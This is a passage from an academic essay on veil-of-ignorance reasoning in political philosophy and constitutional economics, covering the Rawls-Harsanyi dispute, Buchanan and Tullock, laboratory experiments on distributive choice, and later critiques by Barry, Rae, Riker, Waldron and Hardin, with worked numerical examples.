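| Way of judging | Society X | Society Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 18 | 11 | X |
| Certainty equivalent with logarithmic utility | 13.4 | 11.0 | X |
| Certainty equivalent with utility −1/c | 9.0 | 10.9 | Y |
| Lowest payoff | 4 | 10 | Y |

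The two people in the middle rows have the same information, use the same odds and care only about themselves, yet they disagree. Someone whose aversion to risk was about halfway between theirs would find the two societies almost equally good.

Harsanyi answers that the chooser must use the utilities of the people who will hold the three positions, so the chooser's own attitude to risk should not affect the ranking. If the inhabitants all have logarithmic utility, even the cautious newcomer has to rank X first. The newcomers can still disagree, because they may differ about what life is like for the inhabitants. Harsanyi accepted that two utilitarians who are equally intelligent, informed and well-meaning may disagree for this reason.

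### Harsanyi's attack and Rawls's replies

In his 1975 review of Rawls's book, Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker who has to choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires an immediate flight. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash. If he followed maximin, he would have to stay in New York, however safe the flight and however good the job, and for the same reason he could never cross a street.

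Harsanyi also argued that no one can avoid using probabilities. Suppose a woman can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election and one that pays $100 if he loses. If she takes the first, she in effect judges his chance of winning to be at least one half, and if she takes the second, at most one half. In the same way, a person who follows maximin acts as though he were nearly certain to end up in the worst position.

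The two societies show how strong that assumption is. Someone indifferent to risk would choose Y only if he thought his chance of landing in the lowest group was above 69 per cent, with the remaining probability split equally between the other two groups. With logarithmic utility, the threshold is about 45 per cent. Under maximin, Y is better than X whatever the probabilities, and would be even if it paid everyone 4.01.

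Harsanyi's third argument was that the difference principle leads to bad decisions. Suppose a doctor has enough of an antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle favours the cancer patient because he is worse off, although the drug would do the other man far more good.

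Rawls had already replied to an earlier version of this criticism in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974). He wrote that maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty were "two very different things", and he offered reasons for the first that did not depend on the second. He also said that the standard applied to a society's large institutions and was never meant for doctors deciding how to treat their patients.

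In a postscript, Harsanyi called the second reply "singularly inept". A national health service may have to choose between hundreds of thousands of patients who would benefit greatly from treatment and hundreds of thousands who are hopelessly ill, and the difference principle has the same implication there as in the doctor's case. He asked how many people had to be involved before moral principles were supposed to change. His objection works against a distinction based on size, but Rawls could say that he had drawn the line by subject. The difference principle ranks whole systems of institutions by the income and opportunities people can expect over a lifetime, and a medical budget is a small part of such a system.

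Rawls's first reply is the stronger defence. If the difference principle does not rest on a general rule for decisions, the flight to Chicago no longer counts against it. But Rawls then needs another reason why self-interested people who don't know their positions would choose the principle. One reason he gave was that people should not agree to terms they might be unable to keep, and those who ended up poor for the sake of a higher average might well refuse to keep them.

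Daskal traces the disagreement to an axiom called continuity. It implies that if a great gain is better than a modest life, and a modest life is better than a disaster, then some risk of the disaster is small enough to be worth taking for the gain. A defender of Rawls can deny this and say that some losses are so grave that no gain justifies any risk of them. Daskal thinks this reply might save part of Rawls's principle of equal liberty, but not the difference principle. That seems right, because a person might refuse any risk of slavery, but hardly anyone would refuse a tiny risk of earning 9 instead of 10 if they would probably earn 30.

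Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed because they built different moral ideals into their models, not because either made a technical mistake. Harsanyi assumed equal odds of ending up in any position, which expresses the ideal of an impersonal judge who adds up everyone's good, while Rawls left probabilities out to represent free people who owe each other reasons. On this reading, decision theory cannot settle the dispute. Two careful thinkers started from nearly the same veil and arrived at incompatible principles, which is some evidence that a veil alone does not ensure agreement.

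### Real and imagined ignorance

Buchanan and Tullock predicted that real people who cannot foresee their positions will agree on rules, so their prediction is wrong if such people still fail to agree. Rawls argued that certain principles are fair because people would choose them in an imagined fair situation where no one knows their own position. He did not predict what real people will accept, and the principles may be fair even if every rich person rejects them.

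All of these writers assume that people choose in their own interest. For Buchanan and Tullock this describes voters, and agreement has to come from what is good for each of them. Rawls and Harsanyi use self-interest as a device for working out what is fair. A selfish person who might turn out to be anybody has to take everybody's interests into account, and so chooses as a fair-minded person would.

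They also differ over what people are choosing. Buchanan and Tullock were mainly concerned with voting rules, under which a person's wins and losses can even out over many decisions. A choice between X and Y is a single draw for life, so people's attitude to risk matters much more. For that reason alone, people should find it harder to agree on principles of distribution than on procedures.

Laboratory experiments fall between the two. Participants know who they are and keep their own opinions, but they really do not know which payoff they will receive, as in Buchanan and Tullock's case. However, the experimenter creates that ignorance by withholding a fact, and usually tells participants the odds. The stakes are also small, so a cautious choice in the laboratory may be weak evidence of how cautious the same person would be about a lifetime's income.

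### Groups that had to agree

In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) tested two predictions they drew from Rawls: that people who do not know their positions will agree unanimously on a principle, and that they will choose the difference principle. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) describes the full series of experiments, which grew to 98 sessions with groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland.

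The students read about four principles. A society could maximise its lowest income, as Rawls wanted, or its average income, which stood in for Harsanyi's principle. It could also maximise the average after guaranteeing everyone a minimum income, or maximise it while limiting the gap between the richest and the poorest. The students had to pass a test on them. In most versions they also practised choosing alone. After each choice, they drew a slip from a bag to learn their income class and received $1 for every $10,000 of income. Then the group discussed the principles, for about 25 minutes on average, and tried to agree on one by secret ballot. If they agreed, the experimenters picked a distribution that fitted their principle and assigned its five incomes at random. If they did not agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

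Of the 83 groups that needed unanimity, 76 achieved it. The seven failures were all in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly asked groups to vote after five minutes and ended the session at the first deadlock. Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, only one chose to maximise the lowest income. Ten chose to maximise the average income, and about 78 per cent chose to maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum income.

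So the groups agreed, as Rawls had expected, but on a principle that he had considered and rejected. In discussion, students worried that people might go hungry and that a high minimum might discourage work. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who had compared such a choice to buying fire insurance. A homeowner insures against losing everything because that would be a calamity, but he does not spend all he has on making the worst outcome as good as possible.

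The principle also doesn't specify the minimum, so two groups could adopt it and end up in different societies. In the example above, a minimum of 4 or less selects X, because X has the higher average, while any minimum above 4 and up to 10 selects Y. The minimums that real groups set varied a good deal. The averages ranged from about $10,300 to $11,300 at the three North American universities, while the average in Warsaw was $19,700. Within Maryland alone, the standard deviation was $3,900.

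These experiments cannot show that ignorance caused the agreement, because no group knew its members' positions when it chose. The students also had plenty of time to talk, little money at stake and a reason to avoid deadlock, so five students who knew what each would earn might often have agreed too. To measure the effect of ignorance, researchers have to compare people who lack the information with people who have it.

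### Whether the veil changes choices

In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman tested whether reasoning behind a veil of ignorance changes people's later moral judgments, using seven experiments with 6,261 participants. One case was the dilemma in which pushing a man off a footbridge would stop a trolley from killing five others. Some participants first considered what they would want if they had an equal chance of being any of the six, then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma. They accepted the push more often than participants who judged only the ordinary version. Huang and her colleagues found similar shifts in a medical dilemma, in real donations to more and less effective charities, and in views on how self-driving cars should behave.

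A dilemma such as the footbridge does not test Harsanyi's view against Rawls's, even though these results look like support for Harsanyi. Someone dies whichever option people choose, so the worst outcome is the same and maximin ranks the options equally. The experiments do show that imagining a veil can change what people choose, even after they stop imagining it.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, gave people a choice on which Rawls and Harsanyi could disagree. In five online studies, 2,508 people in Britain played a game about harvesting trees. Each player had one of four fields, some with many more trees than others, and earned a bonus for every tree harvested. Participants chose the principle that an AI assistant would follow in helping the group. It could collect trees for the most disadvantaged players, or it could collect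 as many trees as possible, which meant helping those who already had the best fields. Participants in the veil condition chose before learning which field was theirs, while the others already knew.

Participants who did not know their field were more likely to choose the principle of helping the disadvantaged in four of the five studies. In the second study, which had 776 usable participants, the odds of choosing it were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. If half of the informed participants had chosen it, for example, 72 per cent of the uninformed would have done so. The first study gave a ratio of 9.3, but it was small and its margin of error ran from 2.7 to 37.6, so the second study's ratio is a better guide.

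The effect could come from caution, since anyone might get the worst field, or from a concern for fairness, as Weidinger and colleagues argue. In the first study, participants' attitudes to risk accounted for about 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, by a rough statistical measure, while mentions of fairness in their explanations accounted for 51 per cent. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, and a person who helps the worst-off out of caution may still describe the choice as fair. The veil also had an effect in the fourth study, where participants knew that the other players were computer programs, which don't benefit from fair treatment.

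An earlier experiment by the economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch separates fairness from caution more cleanly. Weidinger and colleagues report that people behind a veil gave more weight to the worst position when their choice affected other people than when it affected only themselves. Caution should count equally in both cases, so the difference suggests that fairness has some effect apart from caution.

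The wording of the options also mattered. When Weidinger and colleagues called them "Principle A" and "Principle B" in the fifth study and showed only charts of the results, the veil had no clear effect on choices. They conclude that people need a description in words before they reason morally about a principle. The phrase "most disadvantaged" may also have prompted people to be generous in the other studies.

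Weidinger and colleagues also checked whether participants kept to their principle once they knew their position. After the harvest, they gave each participant a new field and asked what they would choose next time. In the second study, some participants had gained from choosing to help the disadvantaged but would lose from the same choice with their new field. Of these, 66 per cent repeated their choice if they had first made it behind the veil, compared with 30 per cent if they had made it knowing their field. That gap probably overstates the veil's effect. Many of the informed participants had a poor field when they first chose to help poor fields, so they may have been acting from self-interest. The repeat choice was also hypothetical, so they lost nothing by repeating it.

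### Whether people agree more

A veil can change what people choose without bringing them closer together. If it raised support for a principle from 20 per cent to 50 per cent, the effect would be large, but the group would be more divided than before. The studies by Huang and by Weidinger mainly measured the change in choices. But Weidinger and colleagues also found that political views explained very little of what people chose behind the veil, at most 2.5 per cent of the variation in the first study, which gives some hope that left and right could agree there.

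Gerber, Nicklisch and Voigt (2013), in *Strategic Choices for Redistribution and the Veil of Ignorance*, tested the claim about agreement directly. They had 170 people in Hamburg, nearly all of them students, play 32 rounds in groups of ten. In every round each player received 10 units of money to invest, and an independent random draw gave each player a low, middle or high return. Each player also chose one of three rules, and any sharing was only among players who had chosen the same rule. Under the first rule players kept what they earned, under the second they split their earnings equally, and under the third they split them in proportion to what each had invested. Some players knew their return when they chose a rule, some had a hint that ruled out one of the three, and some knew only the odds.

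The share of players who chose to keep their own earnings fell from 67 per cent with full information to 48 per cent with a hint and 35 per cent with no information. Gerber and colleagues had predicted that players with no information would all choose to share in proportion to investment, since that rule protects them from a bad draw and still rewards investing, but only 49 per cent did. They point out that this result contradicts Buchanan and Tullock, who expected greater uncertainty to bring people closer to unanimity.

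One measure of agreement in these figures is the chance that two choices picked at random are the same. Players agreed most with full information, where that chance is about 52 per cent, compared with 39 per cent in each of the other two conditions. This is partly because nobody had to accept a common rule. Players with high returns could leave the sharing groups, and once they had gone, the others had little to gain by sharing.

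After the last round, Gerber and colleagues asked which rule each player would impose on the whole group. This is closer to a constitutional choice, although the answers didn't affect anyone's pay. With no information, 67 per cent named the proportional rule. The chance that two answers matched was about 51 per cent with no information, 47 per cent with full information and 36 per cent with a hint. On this measure, complete ignorance produced slightly more agreement than full information, and partial ignorance produced less. A hint was enough to divide people by interest. Of those imagining a promising hint, 82 per cent wanted everyone to keep their own earnings, compared with 14 per cent of those imagining a poor one.

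Players with no information had no differences of interest, yet they still disagreed. Gerber and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to mistaken expectations. Players who had drawn a high return in one round were more likely to choose a sharing rule in the next, as if they expected their luck to change, although every draw was independent. Two people with the same prospects could therefore judge them differently, like the worker who privately thinks her chance of a high income is nine in ten. This happened even though the experimenters had told everyone the true odds.

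Bjerk (2016), in *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance*, offers more support for Buchanan and Tullock. In his laboratory experiment, participants' views on redistribution became more extreme as they grew more certain of their incomes, and he concluded that most of them wanted redistribution as insurance against bad luck. This fits the argument well because people who may end up rich or poor want a moderate amount of insurance, while people who know their incomes want either a great deal of redistribution or none.

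## Interests, theories and compliance: the debate from 1975

A group that requires unanimous agreement usually keeps its existing arrangements until everyone agrees to change them. The British political philosopher Brian Barry objected in *Political Argument* (1965) that requiring everyone's consent to change favours the people whom existing arrangements suit, since they can keep them by refusing. The factory owners in Buchanan and Tullock's smoke example have this advantage.

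Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, took the objection further. A law can require an act, forbid it or permit it, and a state with no law about smoke has in effect permitted it. If two people disagree about smoke, one of them will live under a policy he never accepted, whatever the group does. Rae concluded that government by everyone's consent is logically impossible, and that attempting it through a unanimity rule protects a man who keeps his twenty-seventh fur coat while a neighbour's sick child goes unfed. He did not think a slightly weaker rule would save the ideal, because if all the members but one can bind the last, somebody is still subject to a decision he opposed, as under majority rule or a dictatorship.

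Buchanan and Tullock had moved the unanimity requirement from policies to rules, but the objection applies to rules too. If the villagers cannot agree on a voting rule, they go without one, and whoever does best without one can hold out for better terms. Uncertainty about the future does not help much here, because people usually know quite well how they are doing now.

### Starting from a fight

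Buchanan answered in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) by asking what people would have without any agreement. The book's fourth chapter, *Constitutional Contract*, begins with two people on an island without law. Each grows food, guards it and steals from the other, until neither can do better by dividing his effort differently. Buchanan's colleague Winston Bush had called the result the natural distribution. It can be very unequal, but both people are wasting effort on guarding and stealing, so both can gain from a truce. In an example from the next chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, the natural distribution gives one man 10 units and the other 2. A truce gives each man 5 more, so they end up with 15 and 7.

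Letting each man keep what he produces may not be enough to secure a truce. Suppose one man would produce 20 units in peace and the other only 4, but while they fight they end up with 10 and 6. The second man gets more by fighting and stealing, so he refuses a truce. If the first man agrees to hand over 5 units, they will have 15 and 9, and both can accept. Buchanan concluded that some redistribution may have to come before people respect each other's property. He added that a promise to pay for public goods through progressive taxes could serve the same purpose.

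Buchanan's reasoning also covers slavery. Someone strong enough to seize nearly everything his neighbour grows can offer to leave the neighbour a little more than bare subsistence if he works without resisting. The neighbour may accept because fighting would leave him with less. Buchanan admitted that this was a "somewhat tortuous interpretation" of slavery, but said he included it to make the theory fully general. If even a slave can consent in this sense, however, unanimous consent is no evidence that the terms are fair.

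Buchanan had also stopped relying on the veil. He noted that in 1962 he and Tullock had assumed people were uncertain enough about their future positions to negotiate as equals, at least in that respect. He now wanted to show that law could arise among people who know they are unequal. This extends the theory to the divided societies that the earlier argument had excluded, but in the new version people agree because fighting leaves them worse off, whether or not they are uncertain.

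Buchanan denied defending the status quo. "We start from here", he wrote, and he asked who could have the right to impose another starting point. He thought people would judge existing rules against what they could expect from a fresh bargain, which he called their renegotiation expectations. Suppose that, years after the truce, the richer man comes to believe that a new fight would leave both men with 6. The poorer man's 7 is still more than he could win by fighting. But if a new truce again added 5 to each man's share, he would have 11, so the old terms now look bad to him. Buchanan expected the richer man to see the danger and accept a change to, say, 13 and 9.

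In a large society, the danger to the rich is that the state will become unwilling to punish people for breaking rules they no longer accept. Buchanan thought that owners of land and money would be more willing to make concessions than people who live by their talents, because talents are harder to take away. He suggested that this partly explained why the children of wealthy families so often seemed more interested in justice than other people did.

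So a unanimity requirement need not freeze the existing distribution, and to that extent Buchanan answers Barry and Rae. But on his account people make concessions only to those who could harm them. The owner of the fur coats has no reason to feed the sick child unless its parents are dangerous, and people not yet born cannot threaten anyone. Buchanan thought that the comparison with lawlessness settled little. In *Beyond Pragmatism*, the book's last chapter, he wrote that even an ardent revolutionary would prefer almost any order to the jungle. He thought it more worthwhile to ask how to change an existing order so that nearly everyone gains.

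### A veil of adjustable thickness

Ten years later, in *The Reason of Rules*, Brennan and Buchanan brought uncertainty back. Their second chapter treats uncertainty as increasing with a rule's generality and duration. Someone choosing a completely general and permanent rule would know as little about his prospects as the people in Rawls's original position.

Brennan and Buchanan preferred the word "uncertainty" to "ignorance" because the design of a proposal affects how uncertain people are. Someone who wants the dairy farmer's support can draft a rule about all prices instead of one about milk. They also thought their version avoided a common objection to Rawls, that real people cannot choose as if they did not know who they were. The dairy farmer knows who he is, and he can vote in his own interest without "shift[ing] moral gears".

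The philosopher Loren Lomasky admired Buchanan's work but doubted that the veil was often thick enough. In *James Buchanan as Political Philosopher*, an essay for the online forum Liberty Matters, he pointed out that people know which generation they belong to, so they can tell much of what they would gain or lose from new rules on pensions and public debt. He wondered whether legislatures should need a supermajority to burden future generations to benefit current recipients, but he was not sure this requirement would work.

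Pensions also show that a lasting rule can win support without making anyone uncertain. Suppose everyone pays 10 a year until the age of 65 and then receives 20 a year until dying at 85. If the scheme will run for only 25 years, a woman of 60 pays 50 and receives 400, while a man of 30 pays 250 and receives nothing. If it is permanent, he pays 350 and receives 400, a gain of 50, ignoring interest. He supports the permanent scheme because he knows he will live to collect from it, and he also knows that the woman gains seven times as much as he does.

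### Same prospects, different predictions

Some critics of Rawls argued that people who knew nothing about themselves would all choose alike, which would leave them nothing to make a contract about. Brennan and Buchanan replied that such people would still make different predictions about how institutions work, and so would still have something to settle by contract.

In *Interests and Theories in Constitutional Choice*, Vanberg and Buchanan (1989) divided a person's preference for a rule into an interest (the results the person wants) and a theory (the results the person expects the rule to produce). Economists usually combine the two and speak only of preferences. Uncertainty about their future positions can align people's interests, but it gives them no reason to share a theory.

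Suppose Ana and Ben have identical farms in an irrigation association, with the same tastes and the same chance of gaining or losing from any project. The association is choosing between simple majority and a two-thirds rule. Both expect the average member to gain 3 from a useful project and lose 5 from a harmful one. They also agree on the effects of a two-thirds rule, but Ben expects simple majority to let through twice as many harmful projects as Ana expects.

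| Rule and prediction | Useful projects passed | Harmful projects passed | Expected gain per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, Ana's prediction | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Simple majority, Ben's prediction | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Two-thirds, both predictions | 6 | 0 | 18 |

Ana votes for simple majority and Ben for two-thirds. Making them less certain about their farms' future would not help, because neither is trying to favour their own farm. They need to know how many harmful projects similar associations have passed under majority rule for every ten useful ones. If the number is below 2.4, simple majority is better for both of them, and if it is higher, two-thirds is.

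Vanberg and Buchanan thought that two ideas of political agreement were complementary, though theorists had usually treated them as rivals. One is a contract, in which people accept terms that serve their interests, and the other is a dialogue, in which they try to persuade each other with reasons. Vanberg and Buchanan reasoned that contracts mainly deal with the part of a preference that comes from interests, while dialogue mainly deals with the part that comes from theories.

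Agreement also means something different in each case. When two people trade apples for oranges, their agreement is good evidence that both expect to gain, and an economist needs no other test. Brennan and Buchanan observed that scientists can agree unanimously on a proposition and all be wrong. Voters who share a mistaken theory can also agree and be wrong. If Ben adopted Ana's prediction and it proved too optimistic, they would have agreed on a rule that served them both badly.

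People also have little reason to improve their theories. Vanberg makes a related point, drawn from Frank Knight, that a player keeps the winnings from learning to play well but shares the benefits of better rules with the other players. A farmer who spent a month studying voting rules would do all the work and get only one member's share of the benefit.

In practice, interests influence theories. A man with a high income has a motive to believe that high taxes do great harm, and he may believe it sincerely. If he were unsure of his future income, he would lose that motive, so a veil might indirectly bring people's theories closer together. But it can't supply evidence or correct ordinary mistakes. For example, the players in the Hamburg experiment who expected their luck to change had nothing to gain from that belief.

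Making a rule more general and more permanent hides people's future positions from them, but it also makes the rule's effects harder to predict. Ana and Ben can look up what happened under majority rule in neighbouring valleys over the past twenty years. If they are choosing a rule to last two centuries, they will know less about their descendants' interests, but they will also have much less evidence to settle their argument.

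### Why disagreement may pass to the rules

The political scientist William Riker doubted that people could separate the choice of rules from the choice of outcomes for long. In a 1980 article on the instability of majority rule, he argued that people learn which institutions produce which results and then prefer the institutions that produce the results they want. People who disagree about outcomes therefore come to disagree about institutions too.

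Suppose three councillors must choose one project. The first prefers a road to a school and a school to a clinic. The second prefers the school, then the clinic, then the road, and the third prefers the clinic, then the road, then the school. The road beats the school by two votes to one, the school beats the clinic, and the clinic beats the road, so whatever the council picks, a majority prefers another project. The council could settle the matter with an agenda that puts two projects to a vote and then matches the winner against the third. But if everyone votes sincerely, the project held back for the second vote always wins. Once the councillors notice this, choosing an agenda is the same as choosing a project, and majority preferences among agendas will form the same cycle. Riker called institutions "congealed tastes", meaning that they last longer than ordinary decisions but are no more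 settled in the end.

Buchanan and Tullock can reply that the councillors in this example know which projects are coming. If they had to adopt one agenda rule for the next hundred decisions, none of them could tell whose favourite project it would help, so they would have no outcomes on which to base a preference. That seems to me a good reply when they adopt the rule, but it is weaker afterwards, because Riker's losers learn from experience which rule keeps making them lose and then try to change it. Vanberg accepts that people look for rules that favour them, and answers that choosing rules needs its own rules, designed to discourage people from seeking privileges. But a group has to choose those rules too, and people who can foresee their effects will be tempted to choose ones that favour them.

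### Disagreement about what is right

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, described a kind of disagreement that would remain even if people did not know their future positions and could better predict the effects of rules. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he argued that citizens disagree about justice and about the procedures for settling those disagreements. For example, two citizens might disagree about whether judges should be able to strike down laws that violate rights, even if neither expects ever to be in court and both agree on how often judges and legislators would make mistakes. One thinks that basic rights should be beyond the reach of a majority, while the other thinks it is insulting to let a few judges overrule millions of voters. Buchanan and Tullock took people's values as given, so their theory offers these two no way to agree.

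Waldron also objected to comparing a constitution with Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Ulysses knew what he wanted and feared only that he would weaken. But a society that entrenches one view of rights after a close debate also binds people who argued for a different view and have not weakened. Waldron proposed letting majorities decide, because majority voting gives each person's opinion equal weight. He recognised that using a majority vote to establish the authority of majority voting would be circular.

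In *Disagreement behind the veil of ignorance* (2014), the philosopher Ryan Muldoon and his colleagues similarly argued that Rawls's veil removes disagreements that come from self-interest but leaves deeper moral ones. They argued that it also changes the structure of disagreement, because people with opposed interests can bargain by trading concessions, whereas people who each want what is best for everyone have no private gains to trade. They therefore proposed treating moral disagreements with models of consensus, in which people revise their opinions in the light of other people's.

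In a well-known model of this kind, by the philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner, people repeatedly average their opinions, giving more weight to those they respect more. Suppose Ana puts the share of harmful projects at 20 per cent and Ben puts it at 60. Ana gives her own opinion a weight of three-quarters and Ben's a weight of one-quarter, while Ben weights the two equally. After one round they are at 30 and 40 per cent, after two at 32.5 and 35, and eventually both reach 33.3. If Ana gave Ben's opinion no weight, she would stay at 20 per cent and his estimate would gradually move to 20 as well. The procedure makes sense for estimates, but it is much less clear why someone who believes that judicial review is wrong should average that belief with its opposite.

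A simpler defence of Buchanan is that people don't need to agree on the best rule. A constitution passes the unanimity test if everybody prefers it to having none, and Waldron's two citizens would probably both accept either arrangement rather than live without a legal system. But this defence fails when the alternative is an existing constitution that one of them already likes, and it leaves open which of the acceptable constitutions they should adopt.

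### Once people know where they stand

Even a unanimous agreement may not last. In the earlier example of the two careers, the high earner can gain 46,000 by leaving the income pool once he knows his position. He will probably leave if he is free to, and if both people could foresee this at the start, their agreement protected neither of them. Assuming he is indifferent to risk, a fine of 100,000 would keep him in the pool only if he thought his chance of having to pay it was above 46 per cent.

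The more people's future incomes could differ, the more reason they have to insure each other beforehand, but whoever turns out lucky also has more reason to break the agreement afterwards. If the two possible incomes had been 55,000 and 45,000, the pair would have had little reason to pool them, and the luckier one could have gained only 5,000 by leaving an equal split.

Even people who gain from a set of rules may want to break them. Buchanan described the truce on the island as a prisoner's dilemma. Each person does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. In his example, one man would gain 3 units by breaking the truce alone and the other would gain 4. With only two people, the truce may hold anyway, because the victim would retaliate and the fight would resume. In a large society, one thief hardly affects how others behave, so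 each person can expect his own cheating to make no difference.

Buchanan therefore expected people to agree on an enforcer along with the rules. He compared the state to a referee whom two boys appoint before a game of marbles. The referee enforces the rules but has no say in how the boys divided the marbles. A state, however, has much more power over its citizens than a referee has over the boys. As the economist Peter Leeson explains in *Government Clubs and Constitutions*, citizens who appoint an enforcer give it a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. If it breaks its side of the agreement, they have nobody stronger to appeal to. Buchanan opened *The Limits of Liberty* with a passage from Knight, who saw "no intellectual solution" to the problem of getting people to obey the rules.

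Compliance also gets harder as the founders die, because the founders may feel bound by a promise their children never made. Buchanan imagined a community where violations make up 0.001 per cent of all behaviour in the first generation and 0.01 per cent in the second, with the same spending on enforcement. The community can spend more on punishment or renegotiate the terms. Buchanan thought punishment would often be hard to sustain in a democracy, because many voters would be the people who resented the rules.

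Some agreements need no enforcer because anyone who leaves loses the benefit along with everyone else. Rae observed that this happens when a group can achieve nothing unless every member takes part, and he gave cartels and alliances between roughly equal states as examples. He argued that a nation is different because it can punish a member who defects, put up with him, or find someone else to do his part. If one taxpayer stops paying, the schools stay open and he can still send his children there.

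### Contract or coordination

The political theorist Russell Hardin thought the problem of enforcement counted against the idea of a constitution as a contract. In *Why a Constitution?* (1989) he argued that a constitution works mainly by coordination. Once most people expect the others to follow it, each has reason to follow it too, much as a motorist has reason to drive on the side that everyone else uses. Hardin (1990), in *Contractarianism*, added that ordinary contracts generally govern exchanges in which each party would like to take the benefit without giving anything in return. A court can enforce such a contract, but no outside body enforces a constitution, he wrote in *Social Yes; Contract No* (2014). He preferred David Hume's word, acquiescence, meaning that people go along with the rules because they would usually lose more by trying to change them.

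Suppose several large and small states can form a union under one of two constitutions. The first is worth 10 to each large state and 6 to each small one, and the second reverses those figures. A state outside any union gets 2. Under the first constitution the small states may be very dissatisfied, but a small state that leaves on its own falls from 6 to 2, so it stays without anyone having to threaten it. By contrast, the high earner in the income pool was better off leaving on his own.

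Hardin also doubted that acquiescence counts as consent. James Madison had inferred assent to the American constitution from the absence of open dissent, less than two years after struggling against strong opposition to get it ratified. In his 1988 review of *The Reason of Rules*, Hardin called this inference a "frail device". *Constitutional catallaxy*, a later paper on Buchanan and Rawls, likewise argues that people can put up with a system of government without accepting it, so agreement on rules is always incomplete. Brennan and Buchanan, however, held that the history of actual states was beside the point, because they were asking whether existing rules could have come from an agreement. That is a fair defence of a test of legitimacy, but it does not support the separate claim that uncertainty leads real people to agree. The survival of a constitution is poor evidence for that claim,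 since people may follow a constitution they never agreed to.

Barry (2010), in *David Hume as a Social Theorist*, rejected the view of social order that Hardin had drawn from Hume. He read Hume as saying that justice rests on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, and that in groups beyond a certain size only a state can make such cooperation work. Barry is surely right about taxes, since people can often gain by evading them even when everyone else pays. But the state that collects taxes depends on judges, soldiers and officials who recognise the same constitution, and an official who alone takes orders from a rival government usually achieves nothing. Coordination among officials could therefore provide the enforcement that gets taxpayers to cooperate, in which case Hardin would be right about officials and Barry about taxpayers.

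Coordination can explain why the small states stay in a union they dislike, but not how the states chose between the two constitutions, which uncertainty could help explain. If no state knew its future size and each was equally likely to be large or small, both constitutions would be worth 8 on average, and all the states could accept whichever one somebody proposed. After they learn their sizes, each small state still loses 4 by leaving alone. But if the small states could leave together and form a union worth 7 to each of them, fear of being left alone would no longer keep them in the original union.

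## When uncertainty prevents agreement: economic theory from 1971

States that do not yet know their future sizes can all accept a constitution that half of them would oppose a year later, once they know, so the timing of this information matters. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) analyzes what happens when information arrives too early.

Suppose one farmer has land on a hill and another has land in a valley. In a wet year the hill farm yields 90 sacks of grain and the valley farm 10, and in a dry year the yields are reversed. Both kinds of year are equally likely, and both farmers value grain by its square root, as in the example of the two careers. Without sharing, each farmer's uncertain harvest is worth as much to him as a certain 40 sacks. If they agree to split the two harvests equally, each is sure of 50. But if a reliable forecaster announces a wet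 year before they sign, the hill farmer will refuse to share. The forecast doesn't change the total harvest, but each farmer would have given up as much as 10 sacks beforehand to prevent it.

Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer was writing about people trading claims to corn, not choosing rules, and he concluded that a risk-averse community would pay an informed outsider to say nothing until its members had traded. The effect supports Buchanan and Tullock's argument well because only the farmers' knowledge has changed.

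The forecast does no harm if the farmers have already signed and neither can back out. It may help them, since they can plant crops that suit the weather. Hirshleifer noted that people have to weigh this gain against the insurance they lose if the forecast comes before they sign. If the forecast let each farmer grow 8 more sacks, the gain would make up for the loss, because an even chance of 98 or 18 sacks is worth as much to them as a sure 50. Farmers who signed first and heard the forecast afterwards would do better, with 58 each.

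Each farmer is nevertheless tempted to learn the forecast before signing. If the hill farmer alone could learn it, he would sign before a dry year and refuse before a wet one, and so end up with 50 in a dry year and 90 in a wet one instead of 50 every year. In Hirshleifer's example, public news about next year's corn is worth nothing to a community of identical people, while someone who hears it alone can increase his corn in a good year from 200 units to 333. If the valley farmer suspects that his neighbour knows the forecast, he should take the neighbour's willingness to sign as a reason not to sign himself.

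### Waiting for the announcement

People who must all agree can also delay a decision until they learn more. Ginzburg (2024), in *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance*, imagines a railway through two regions, each of which must approve it and help pay for it. Once the line exists, a firm will build a factory worth 1 to whichever region gets it. If the railway costs each region 0.3, a region supports it as long as its chance of getting the factory is at least 30 per cent. The regions can therefore agree even if one has a 70 per cent chance and the other only 30. After the firm names a region, the other one blocks the railway for good.

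Suppose the firm may announce at any moment that it has chosen A, but would not reveal a choice of B until the line was built. The longer it says nothing, the less likely A is to get the factory. B gains by waiting, because if the firm announces A, B can avoid paying for A's factory. But B has to vote yes before A's chance falls below 30 per cent. If the odds are even at the start and B is patient, the probability that the regions approve the railway is 71 per cent. If the railway costs each of them 0.4, A stops supporting it sooner, so B has to agree sooner, and the probability rises to 83 per cent even though the project is worse. A deadline that made both regions vote immediately would get either version approved for certain. Ginzburg finds that a deadline is often the best remedy because such committees tend to wait too long.

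### A reform that most people would gain from

In the examples so far, people agree because they do not know who will gain. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that the same uncertainty can lead voters to reject a reform that most of them would support if they knew how it would affect them.

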